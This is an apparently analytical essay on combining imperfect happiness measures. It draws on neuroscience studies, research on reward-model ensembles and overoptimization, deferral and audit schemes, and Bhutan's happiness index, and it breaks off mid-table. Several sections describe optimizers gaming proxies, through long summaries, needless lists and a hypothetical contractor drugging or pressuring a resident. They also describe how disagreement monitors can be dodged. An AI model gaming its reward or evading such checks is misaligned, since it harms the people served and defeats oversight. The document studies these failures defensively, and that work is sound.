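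In the brain recordings, 43 of 127 electrodes showed a significant change in the strength of a slow rhythm after stimulation, compared with 7 after sham stimulation. Recordings of ten of the patient's natural smiles from earlier days showed no such pattern. A neural measure could therefore have distinguished stimulated laughter from an ordinary smile, at least in this patient. But polite smiles may involve much less joy than her stimulated laughter did, and a current may disturb brain rhythms regardless of how the person feels. The recordings may have detected the current instead of a difference in happiness. Detecting the current would still help a home that wanted to catch the contractor.

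The measures also didn't always change at the same current. In the second patient, a smile appeared at a lower current than an improvement in mood. The longest session lasted about an hour, and the first patient's pleasant feeling faded within seconds of the current stopping, so nobody knows whether the measures would continue to agree for months.

Such effects are also rare. Fernández-Baca Vaca and colleagues note that stimulation very seldom produces merriment, and Picard, Mulatti and colleagues (2026), in *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation*, added only three cases of ecstatic feelings to two earlier ones in people whose seizures don't cause such feelings. All these patients had epilepsy, and surgeons chose the electrode sites for medical reasons, so the cases show that stimulation can move several measures together but give little evidence of how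 easily it would do so in other people.

### Devices that respond to a brain signal

Treatments for depression come closer to an optimizer that uses several measures over a long period. In one treatment, a closed-loop device records brain activity and delivers a current when it detects a marker of the patient's symptoms. Clinicians then assess the symptoms separately, mostly by interviewing the patient.

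*Closed-loop neuromodulation*, a 2026 review, describes a study of one patient whose symptom marker was fast activity in the amygdala. A device stimulated a different brain region whenever it detected this activity, and the patient had a rapid and lasting remission. According to *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, successful treatment has reduced such markers along with the symptoms. This agreement is encouraging but not very surprising, since researchers choose a marker because it follows the patient's symptoms.

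*Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* summarizes a study of 26 patients in which a slow rhythm in a deep brain region was associated with symptoms of depression. Long-term stimulation reduced the rhythm, and measures of depression, anxiety and quality of life also improved while patients knew they were receiving treatment. But the rhythm also changed with passing anxiety, so a drop in it could mean that a patient was less depressed or only that they were less anxious at that moment.

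There is still very little evidence for closed-loop treatment in particular. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* (2025) found five studies that qualified for its review. Each had between one and five patients, and only one study concerned depression.

Expectation can also raise a patient's answers and a clinician's ratings together. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* reports that more than 80% of patients responded to conventional stimulation in a study where everyone knew the current was on. But two large trials ended early because interim results showed no significant difference between active stimulation and the control condition.

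More recent results are better. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* describes a 24-week study in which 90% of patients responded and 70% reached remission. Researchers also looked for signs of recovery in recordings from the implants, which depend less on what the patient and clinician hope to see. An ongoing trial compares closed-loop with fixed stimulation under blinded conditions, which should help to separate the device's effect from that of patients' and clinicians' hopes.

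### Which proxies move together most easily

Self-reports and expressions seem to be the easiest two measures to move together. Reappraisal, some drugs and stimulation at a few electrode sites raise both by changing how people feel. Politeness can also raise both, even when people feel no different. A contractor could exploit this without surgery by encouraging the postman to see his situation more cheerfully, or by letting him know that complaints would upset the staff.

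Heart rate and skin conductance often change with this pair, but they also rise when people are anxious or hiding a feeling. Counting arousal as happiness would therefore reward some of the actions the home wants to detect. Choices are easier to change without changing the other measures, as the Parkinson's patients show, so they are a poor substitute for asking people how they feel.

The evidence is least certain for neural signals. They differed between stimulation and natural smiles in one patient, but in depression they tended to improve along with the other measures. A brain signal that detects unusual interventions could be useful even if it carries no information about pleasure.

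## Machine-learning experiments with several reward models

Unlike the researchers who gave people drugs or electric currents, AI developers routinely try to get the highest possible score on an imperfect measure, and they can control how hard they try. Their experiments are therefore useful evidence on how combined proxies hold up under optimization pressure. However, the developers are trying to improve the quality of a text, such as a summary or an assistant's answer, rather than anyone's happiness.

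### A large model in place of the truth

The proxy is a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score that predicts how highly people would rate the answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. They can then optimize against it in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score, much as the leisure service chose among its evenings. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjust the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

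Testing whether higher scores mean better answers requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and asking people is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies and treated the gold model's score as the true quality, so they could see when a proxy's score stopped tracking it.

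As the pressure increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, quality would peak at about 1,400 answers and return to its starting level at about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after looking at searches of up to 1,000 answers, and then tested it successfully on searches of up to 60,000.

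Proxies trained on more data did better, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Gao and colleagues think the decline is mostly extremal Goodhart, in which the optimizer finds answers unlike any that the proxy learned from. If they are right, adding proxies is less likely to solve the problem, because averaging works best against random noise.

### Average, minimum or penalty

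In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with five reward models instead of one. All five learned from the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the training examples. The scores from a model with 7 billion parameters were treated as the true reward. In some experiments, the researchers mislabelled 25% of the training pairs because human raters often disagree.

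The experiments compared a plain average, the minimum rule, and an average minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the five scores. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers and correct labels, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With mislabelled data, the improvement was up to about 75%. But with the plain average, the gold score began to decline under heavy optimization pressure, which did not happen with the other two rules.

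The decline was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Using the minimum or the variance penalty reduced it, but did not eliminate it unless the researchers also added a KL penalty, which discourages the language model from moving far from its original behaviour. A small KL penalty was enough with either rule. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, which made the language model's answers noticeably worse. Going from four reward models to five made little difference in most cases.

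Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from real people and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Language models first learn from a large amount of general text (pretraining) and then from examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models of each size with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times to compare ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members did not.

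The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected text to text that the language model wrote without selection. The researchers selected the best of 64 summaries or of 32 assistant answers.

| Task and size of reward models | Single model | Average, shared pretraining | Average, separate pretraining | Minimum, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
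| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Answers, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Answers, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.6% |
| Answers, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

Separate pretraining improved the average in every row. The minimum rule beat the average only for the smallest summary models, by less than a point, and Eisenstein and colleagues judged it generally worse than the other rules. In the last row, the minimum rule did worse with separately pretrained models than the average did with models that shared their pretraining.

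Another of their measurements shows why separate pretraining helps. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining gave those summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The models with the same pretraining therefore shared about half of the first model's overstatement, as measured by the models with different pretraining. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this, because all 25 reward models of this size scored about 71% on it.

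The two studies' results on the minimum rule differ, probably because their reward models made different kinds of mistakes. Coste and colleagues got their main results with very small models (44 million parameters), and the mislabelled data made those models' scores differ more. The minimum rule helps mainly against rare, very large errors, and better reward models make fewer of them. Eisenstein and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the rule's slight advantage among their smallest summary models.

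### Mistakes that every reward model made

Eisenstein and colleagues found some failures that none of their ensembles prevented. When they used reinforcement learning to make an assistant more helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. In the human preference data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, so people had not favored them. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying, and optimization greatly exaggerated this preference.

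Rewarding factual accuracy had the opposite effect. Summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Ensembles helped only slightly on this task, since all the reward models gave high scores to the same simple strategy.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles of reward models show uncertainty well for borderline answers, but can underestimate it for answers far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the language model towards such answers, where all the reward models may err in the same direction. If they all score a bad answer highly, then taking the average, taking the minimum and adding a penalty for disagreement all fail.

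Even where ensembles helped, they sometimes only reduced the damage. Using the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL penalty on the summarizer to a tenth of its previous value. The average score given by the larger judge then fell by about 1.4 points when the summarizer was trained against single reward models, and by about 0.45 when it was trained against an average of separately pretrained ones.

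The judge may also have missed some of the damage, because it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. A second judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2 that was not trained on those data, found more cases in which further optimization made the text worse. An experiment can therefore underestimate the reward models' shared errors if its judge shares them too.

### Larger panels in 2026

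Afrin and Shihab avoided this problem by using mathematics questions with known answers. They tested all 31 panels that could be formed from five AI judges on 120 questions, with 32 candidate answers per question. The small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so even a perfect judge could have found a correct answer to only 44 of the questions.

With all five judges, the plain average chose a correct answer to 12 questions, and the minimum rule did so for 13. The judge that had done best on separate questions, used alone, chose correctly on only 9. More complicated rules, including one that weighted the judges by how their errors varied together, got between 11 and 13. A difference of one question could easily be due to chance, so no rule showed a real advantage over the plain average.

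The full panel chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overstated the winning answer's score by 0.107 less on the judges' common scale (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). The evidence that panels reduce score inflation is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve choices. The differences might have been larger with a stronger language model that gave the judges more correct answers to find.

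Afrin and Shihab also checked whether the choice of model used as ground truth matters. They compared two judges from different model families, neither on the panels. The judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics questions and −0.21 on open-ended ones, so a panel could score well with one judge and badly with the other. Questions about happiness are more like the open-ended ones because they have no answer key.

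*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes, with no optimizer involved. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the answer that most of 100 people had given counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent.

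On the first dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, the best single judge 71.8%, and the average judge only about 67.5%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But identifying the best judge requires knowing some correct answers, so a panel is still a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which judge to trust.

Choosing models from different developers helped little, since errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the human answers, and these panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges across the three datasets.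 The AI models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make more or less similar errors.

### The limits of better ensembles

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why averaging helps. If a proxy is close to the true reward on the language model's original outputs, the improvement from optimizing the proxy largely carries over to the true reward. Averaging reward models from different training runs can bring the proxy closer, but it doesn't remove errors that every run shares, such as a bias toward long summaries.

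The amount of human feedback also limits how much optimizing a proxy can raise the gold score. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the OpenAI experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidate answers. It trained single proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could achieve. The improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand to a million comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

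They also prove a bound in a simplified model. If true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average improvement is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise the bound. The reason is that answers outside the comparisons are only of average expected quality, whatever score a proxy gives them.

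The proof covers any method of using the comparisons, so in this model an ensemble cannot beat the bound if its members all learned only from the same comparisons. Real reward models do better than the assumptions allow, because they generalize from one answer to similar ones. Even so, the result is a reason to collect new information instead of training more reward models on the old data.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from one reward model. They trained a model with eight parallel components, then merged the components into one by averaging their parameters. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the better versions generally got higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models under the average, minimum and variance-penalty rules. The gold score still fell somewhat after its peak. The gold model had learned from the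 same preference data as the proxies, so it may have missed some errors it shared with them.

Adding a poor measure can also make a combination worse, even if it differs from the others. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a paper on image generation, proposes that optimizers mostly exploit the reward models that predict human preferences worst, because their scores are the easiest to raise without improving the picture. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the care home, where the questionnaire was the easiest proxy to raise.

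### Applying the results to happiness

The most useful lesson for happiness measures is that where they come from matters more than how many there are. Adding a fifth reward model of the same kind helped little, while pretraining the models separately helped in every comparison in the table. The care home would probably learn more from the daughter's account of her father's week than from a fifth questionnaire. But Kohli's results show that measures can look different and still share errors. For example, a questionnaire would share errors with a brain-scan program trained on people's answers.

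The results also suggest using a plain average unless one of the measures is prone to rare, huge errors. This advice is less reliable for happiness, because all the reward models in an ensemble were meant to measure the same thing, while a smile camera and a wristband often measure different things. The experiments also had a gold model or an answer key to show when quality began to fall. A care home has neither, so it could fail to notice when further optimization starts to make residents less happy.

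The largest difference is that the optimizer in these experiments couldn't change the judges, whereas the contractor can change the postman. A language model that writes longer summaries exploits a mistake that the reward models already make, without changing their parameters. A closer equivalent would be a language model that could edit all five reward models to give every answer the top score, and then no rule for combining their scores would help. The gains that Coste and colleagues measured are therefore evidence about exploiting flaws in fixed proxies, not about how well a combination would resist the pill.

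The difference also weakens a standard remedy, which is to stop periodically, collect new human ratings and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under some simplifying assumptions, dividing reinforcement learning into k such rounds would raise the final gold score by βd log k. The new ratings help because they come from people the language model hasn't altered, but the postman may already have been altered.

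## Using disagreement between measures as a signal to stop or ask

Deferral uses the scores to decide whether to act at all, whereas the average, the minimum rule and the disagreement penalty use them to pick an action. The care home could let the contractor go ahead when the postman's four proxies roughly agree, and make it stop or ask somebody when the spread of their scores passes a threshold. The target is again his momentary pleasure, though the experiments are mostly about the quality of a text or a robot's route.

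Afrin and Shihab measure the spread as

D = (1/J) Σ (r_j − R)²,

where r_j is the score from proxy j and R is the average of all J scores. An option that scores 9 on self-report, 8 on smiling and 2 on calm has an average of 6.3 and a D of about 9.6. An option that scores 6 on each has a D of 0. With a threshold of 4, the home would act on the second and refer the first to a human.

The formula works only if the scores have comparable zero points. Reward models trained on pairs of answers learn only which answer is better, so one model could score every answer three points higher than another model does and still make the same predictions. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, warns that these arbitrary offsets can inflate the spread. People have offsets too, so if the postman's pulse is naturally fast, the wristband will disagree with the other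 proxies all day unless the home compares each reading with his usual level.

### What agreement can hide

Suppose each proxy's error is the sum of a shared part c and a separate part u, and the parts are independent. The variance of the average's error is then Var(c) + Var(u)/J. D does not depend on c, and its expected value is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Four proxies with a shared variance of 4 and a separate variance of 1 have an expected D of 0.75, and their average has an error variance of 4.25. If the shared variance is 0 and the separate variance is 4, the expected D rises to 3 and the average's error variance falls to 1. The home would defer more often with the second set, even though that set's average is much more accurate.

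Afrin and Shihab prove that shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. Each score is the postman's true pleasure plus a proxy's error. If a quantity h varies between afternoons and averages zero, adding it to his pleasure and subtracting it from every proxy's error leaves every score the same. Suppose all four proxies read 8 after an afternoon in the garden and 4 after a card game. His pleasure may have been 8 and then 4, or it may have been 4 and then 8, with every proxy four points too high in the garden and four points too low at cards. No calculation on the scores can tell these cases apart, so the home needs outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors behave.

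Outside evidence also has errors. If the daughter underrates one of her father's afternoons by two points, all four proxies will seem to overrate it by two points, just as they would if they shared an error. A second witness can solve this. Let e be the error in the average score, and let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of the two witnesses. Subtracting each witness's rating from the score gives e − η₁ and e − η₂. If all three errors average zero and are unrelated, the average product of these differences over many afternoons is the variance of e.

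Afrin and Shihab tested this in a simulation where the true variance was 0.625. With a very noisy witness, the estimated variance was 1.626 using one witness and 0.623 using two. Real witnesses may well share errors, especially if both judge the postman by his voice on the phone. The method also needs a lot of data. When they tried to put a guaranteed limit on the error of AI judges using 80 pairs of answers to mathematics questions, the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

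### Does disagreement track mistakes?

The best evidence for deferral comes from tracking how much reward models agree while a language model trains. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarizer by reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, they had it write five summaries of each test post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for pairs with different pretraining. Developers could therefore have used the falling correlation as a warning that the summarizer was writing summaries the reward models couldn't judge reliably.

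However, the summarizer was trained against a single reward model, so there was little pressure on it to exploit errors that the others shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained against a whole ensemble, the resulting models produced overlong summaries and needless lists that every member scored highly. Disagreement seems to be a better warning sign when the optimizer targets one proxy than when it targets all of them.

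Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement predicts error. They made ensembles by copying one pretrained language model, giving each copy a new random final layer and training it on its own random half of the human comparisons. They treated the predictions of a separate model, trained on all the human data, as the truth and used them to label the ensembles' training data. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error.

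If disagreement and error both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that deferring on the tenth of cases with the most disagreement catches about a quarter of the worst tenth of errors and misses the other three-quarters. Deferring on a random tenth of cases would catch about a tenth of them.

Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose which 4,096 comparisons people should label. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Earlier work found that the same technique helped in about three quarters of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games tested. Gleave and Irving suspect their ensembles failed because all the members came from one pretrained model and so resembled one another. The later finding that separate pretraining makes ensembles more robust supports this explanation. Afrin and Shihab also tried choosing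 training questions by disagreement, but three pairs of training runs were too few to show whether it helped.

Happiness measures from different families, such as smiles and pulse, should have less in common than copies of one language model. But disagreement between them may also be weaker evidence of error, because two such measures can differ even when both are correct.

### False alarms

Suppose the home expresses the postman's smiles and his questionnaire answers in standard deviations from his own averages, and defers whenever they differ by more than 2. (For two measures, D is a quarter of the squared gap, so this is a threshold of 1 on D.) If both measures are normally distributed and correlate at r, the gap has a variance of 2(1 − r). Its standard deviation is 1.18 at r = 0.3 and 0.77 at r = 0.7, so the gap will exceed the threshold in about 9% of ordinary moments in the first case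 and about 1% in the second.

The table also covers four measures, assuming that every pair correlates at r and the home defers when the largest gap exceeds 2. The last two columns, again for two measures, show the threshold that would keep false alarms at 1% and how often that threshold would catch tampering that raises one measure by two standard deviations.

| Correlation | False alarms, two measures | False alarms, four measures | Threshold for 1% false alarms, two measures | Tampering caught at that threshold |
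|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 33% | 3.05 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 19% | 2.58 | 28% |
| 0.7 | 1% | 5% | 2.00 | 50% |

In the American film experiments, reported feelings had an average correlation of 0.49 with behaviour and 0.28 with bodily signals, so the first two rows are the realistic ones. At a correlation of 0.3, hourly readings over a 16-hour day would produce about 1.5 false alarms a day with two measures and about five with four. Adding proxies therefore means more false alarms, unless the home also raises the threshold, in which case it will miss more tampering.

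Most alarms would also be false if tampering is rare. Suppose the contractor tampers with the questionnaire 1% of the time, and the threshold for two measures is 2. About one alarm in 19 would be real at a correlation of 0.3, and about one in three at 0.7. Staff who find nothing wrong 18 times out of 19 will probably stop looking carefully.

The home can reduce false alarms by comparing only measures that normally agree well, such as smiles and reported amusement during comedies. If much of the disagreement between single readings is noise, it could also compare weekly averages. But averaging would dilute the effect of a single afternoon of tampering, and any alarm would come only after the fact.

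### Asking what "happy" means

A system that raises an alarm when measures disagree would be more useful if it also worked out what the disagreement is about and asked a human to resolve it. In 2022, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at the company Aligned AI built a test of this ability called HappyFaces, which they describe in the forum post *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation*. It consists of photographs of faces with a word printed across them. In the labelled photographs, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has the word "SAD". A program trained on these photographs could learn either to recognize expressions or to read the words, and the labels don't show which one its makers want.

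The program also receives unlabelled photographs, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". It must produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. A human can then say how to classify a single mixed photograph. The answer tells the program its goal as well as that photograph's label, so it is a good use of the human's time.

The fewer mixed photographs a program needs, the better. Aligned AI's method scored 0.925 when 10% of the unlabelled photographs were mixed. A program that learned only to read would score 0.75 on average, since it would get every word and half the expressions right. Aligned AI compared its method with DivDis, which Lee and colleagues introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. DivDis learns several classifiers that fit the labelled data but disagree elsewhere, then uses a little extra information, such as a few labels,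 to choose between them. It tends to work best when about half the photographs are mixed. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) continued this work in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*.

One commenter on the post objected that the task is closer to sorting photographs into four groups than to coping with the unfamiliar. This seems right, because the program sees all four combinations before anyone tests it. According to the footnotes, the eventual aim is to notice the ambiguity from a single photograph. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* criticizes methods like DivDis because their success depends on matching the learning algorithm to the unlabelled data, and learning more classifiers doesn't remove this dependence.

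In the postman example, a program using the method could detect that "happy" might mean smiling or giving high answers, and ask which one the home cares about. It would need cases where the two differ, but the pill raises both, so the program would have nothing to ask about. The right answer might also be "neither", since the home wants pleasure, and smiles and answers are only signs of it.

### Treating the fee as a clue

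Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the designer's instructions instead of the data. They treat a stated reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer considered. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass, but tests it where there is only dirt and grass, and never thinks about lava. Every reward function that gives the same behaviour on dirt and grass fits the designer's choice equally well, including those that forbid lava.

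In their model, a reward function is a list of weights w on features of the route, such as the number of steps on grass. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes that the stated reward produces in training. The probability that the designer really meant w is proportional to

P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the probability before seeing the stated reward, and w·φ̃ is how good the training behaviour would be if w were the true reward. A larger β means more trust in the designer's skill. Z(w) corrects for reward functions that score all behaviour highly. The robot draws a sample of plausible reward functions and takes the route whose worst score among them is highest. This applies a minimum rule to possible meanings instead of instruments.

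One experiment resembles the problem of combining proxies. The robot has two sensors that always agree about the terrain in training. In the test, one sensor reads some new squares as grass and the other reads them as the target. A robot that takes the stated reward literally may head for these squares, while the cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors recognize. In a harder version, the robot has no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square, and it still largely avoids the lava. It does less well when the designer's reward depends on a classifier's guess about each square, because it then has to infer the designer's meaning from routes planned on those guesses instead of on the raw measurements.

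These results come from experiments in small grid worlds and aren't guaranteed to hold elsewhere. The true reward has to be among the possibilities the robot considers, and the model assumes that designers make random mistakes, not systematic ones. The robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be key to using the method well.

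Inverse reward design has an advantage over watching the spread of the scores, because it could lead the contractor's system to avoid the pill even when all four proxies agree. The system needs some measurement that separates a drugged postman from an undrugged one. It can then treat the drug like the lava in the original paper's example, as an unfamiliar risk, because the home never showed what it thinks of drugged residents. For the same reason, it might also avoid a harmless new experience, such as a resident's first trip to the seaside.

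### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove guarantees in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, but for an idealized agent that nobody could run in full. The agent considers many possible models of how the world works and gives each one a probability based on what it has seen. If its pessimism β is 0.95, it keeps just enough of the most probable models to cover 95% of the total probability. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

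The agent also has a mentor, who may be a human. Before each action it picks a plausible model of the world and a plausible model of the mentor, and estimates how well the mentor would do. It hands over the choice if that estimate beats its own pessimistic one by more than a random margin, or if its pessimistic estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove three results:

- In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor.
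- The probability that it asks the mentor falls towards zero.
- If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before.

The third result applies even to disasters that nobody has thought of. The true model of the world can be altered so that all reward stops forever once a certain event happens, such as somebody drugging the postman's tea. Until that event happens, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can count against the altered one. If β is high enough, the altered model stays among those the agent considers. The agent's worst-case estimate for drugging the tea is then zero reward, so it does something else or asks the mentor. The chance that this protection ever fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the initial probability of the altered model. If that probability is 1%, a β of 0.999 limits the risk to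 10%, and a β of 0.9999 limits it to 1%.

The pessimistic agent always has a model that predicts disaster from any untried action. An ensemble of reward models has no such member, so all its models can score a strange new answer highly.

This protection has serious drawbacks, however. The proofs assume that the true model of the world is among the agent's possibilities and that observed rewards never fall to zero. The agent's calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models. The protection applies to good novelties as well as bad ones, including a first trip to the seaside. It also covers only actions that the agent would be the first to take. If the mentor once sedates a distressed resident, sedation is no longer unprecedented, though secret sedation still might be.

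### An optimizer that prefers agreement

If the home doesn't pay the contractor for time spent deferring, the contractor has a reason to look for actions that keep the proxies in agreement, whether or not those actions please the postman.

Suppose ordinary pleasures trigger a deferral a third of the time, as in the table's first row for four measures, and the pill never does. A better life costs the contractor 10 units for each point on all four proxies, but it earns the fee on only two thirds of occasions. Its cost per paid point therefore rises to about 15 while the pill's stays at 2, so the rule makes the pill relatively more attractive. Like the minimum rule, it also penalizes quiet pleasures such as an afternoon in the garden.

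Afrin and Shihab describe the same danger in systems that discard cases on which AI judges disagree. Such a filter may remove difficult but honest cases and keep those that all the judges confidently get wrong.

Random audits don't have this weakness. The home could run a separate test, such as a blood test, on a fixed share of days, however well the four proxies agree. If it audits 2% of days and the test always detects the pill, a contractor who uses the pill every day has an 87% chance of being caught within 100 days. Finding a drug takes far fewer checks than measuring a small shared error precisely. The contractor must not be able to predict the audit days, and the test has to look for the right drug.

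Paying the contractor a flat fee for deferred moments would also give it less reason to seek agreement. But if the fee is too high, the contractor may defer whenever making an afternoon good would take some effort.

### Whom to ask

The obvious person to ask is the postman, but if the contractor has already influenced him, asking him may only give the contractor's plan false legitimacy.

Asking him on arrival, before the contractor acts, avoids this problem. Asking once what the goal means, as Aligned AI does, suits this purpose better than asking for approval after each alarm, but it works only for questions that somebody foresaw.

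Outside judges can help with later questions, provided that the contractor does not pay them, choose them or write the reports they read. Somebody other than the contractor should also describe the plan, because a doctor who hears about "a mild evening supplement" may agree to something she would refuse under its proper name.

Even an honest judge may not see what is wrong with a complicated plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, but would be unlikely to stumble into it. Their agent therefore asks the mentor to choose the action and never proposes one for approval. In the care home, a nurse would decide how the postman spends his afternoon without seeing the contractor's proposal. She would be very unlikely to think of the pill, though she might also miss a clever improvement.

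The home must also decide what to do while it waits for an answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several baselines for their cautious robot, including staying where it started. Behaving much as it had in training worked best in their tests. For the postman, that would mean continuing his ordinary routine, including any medicine his doctor has already prescribed. Stopping everything at each alarm could do more harm than the action in question, especially if there are several false alarms a day.

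## National happiness indices that became policy targets

Some governments have made a combined measure of happiness an official goal. Bhutan has done so the longest, and its target is well-being in a broad sense, including the state of the countryside. In the Chinese province of Jiangsu, local officials had similar goals to meet, and some of them reportedly told people what answers to give.

### How Bhutan decides who is happy

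Bhutan's Fourth King, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, introduced the idea of Gross National Happiness (GNH) in the 1970s, and the 2008 constitution directs the state to promote the conditions for pursuing it. The government needed a way to measure its progress, so in December 2007 the Centre for Bhutan Studies, a research institute, began interviewing 950 people for three to four hours each. It then chose 72 indicators and counted a person as happy only if they had enough of every one. *An Extensive Analysis of GNH Index* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2012) reports that nobody met this standard.

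This first index was close to a minimum rule, since one shortfall was enough to fail a person. The researchers tried 13 other sets of indicators before settling on the version that Bhutan has used since 2010. It works in four steps:

1. Interviewers collect answers on 33 indicators, grouped into nine domains.
2. Each indicator has a sufficiency cut-off, and a person either meets it or doesn't.
3. The nine domains have equal weight, and each domain divides its weight among its indicators. A person's score is the total weight of the indicators on which they meet the cut-off.
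4. Anyone who scores at least 66% counts as happy. Everyone else is "not yet happy".

The cut-offs include at least eight hours of sleep, no more than eight hours of work, six years of schooling and 26 healthy days in the past month. Others involve more judgement. For life satisfaction, a person rates five parts of life, such as family and work, and needs at least 19 points out of 25.

The national index is

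GNH = H + (1 − H) × A,

where H is the share of people who are happy and A is the average score of those who are not yet happy. In 2022, H was 48.1% and A was 57.9%, so the index was 0.481 + 0.519 × 0.579 = 0.781.

Ura and colleagues give three reasons for not requiring more than 66%. Some indicators don't suit everyone (an atheist may never pray), survey answers contain errors, and people should be free to do without things they don't value. They also gave the more subjective answers only about 17% of the weight. Trends in such answers are hard to interpret because people may start to compare themselves with others as roads and schools reach their village, and so rate the same life lower.

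### A respondent just below the line

Suppose an interviewer visits Dawa, an invented 52-year-old farmer who never went to school. The table lists the indicators and weights that *GNH 2022* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2023) used for the latest index. We assume that someone who lives in the countryside meets the indicator for urban issues.

| Domain | Indicators and their shares of the domain | Cut-offs Dawa misses | Domain score |
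|---|---|---|---|
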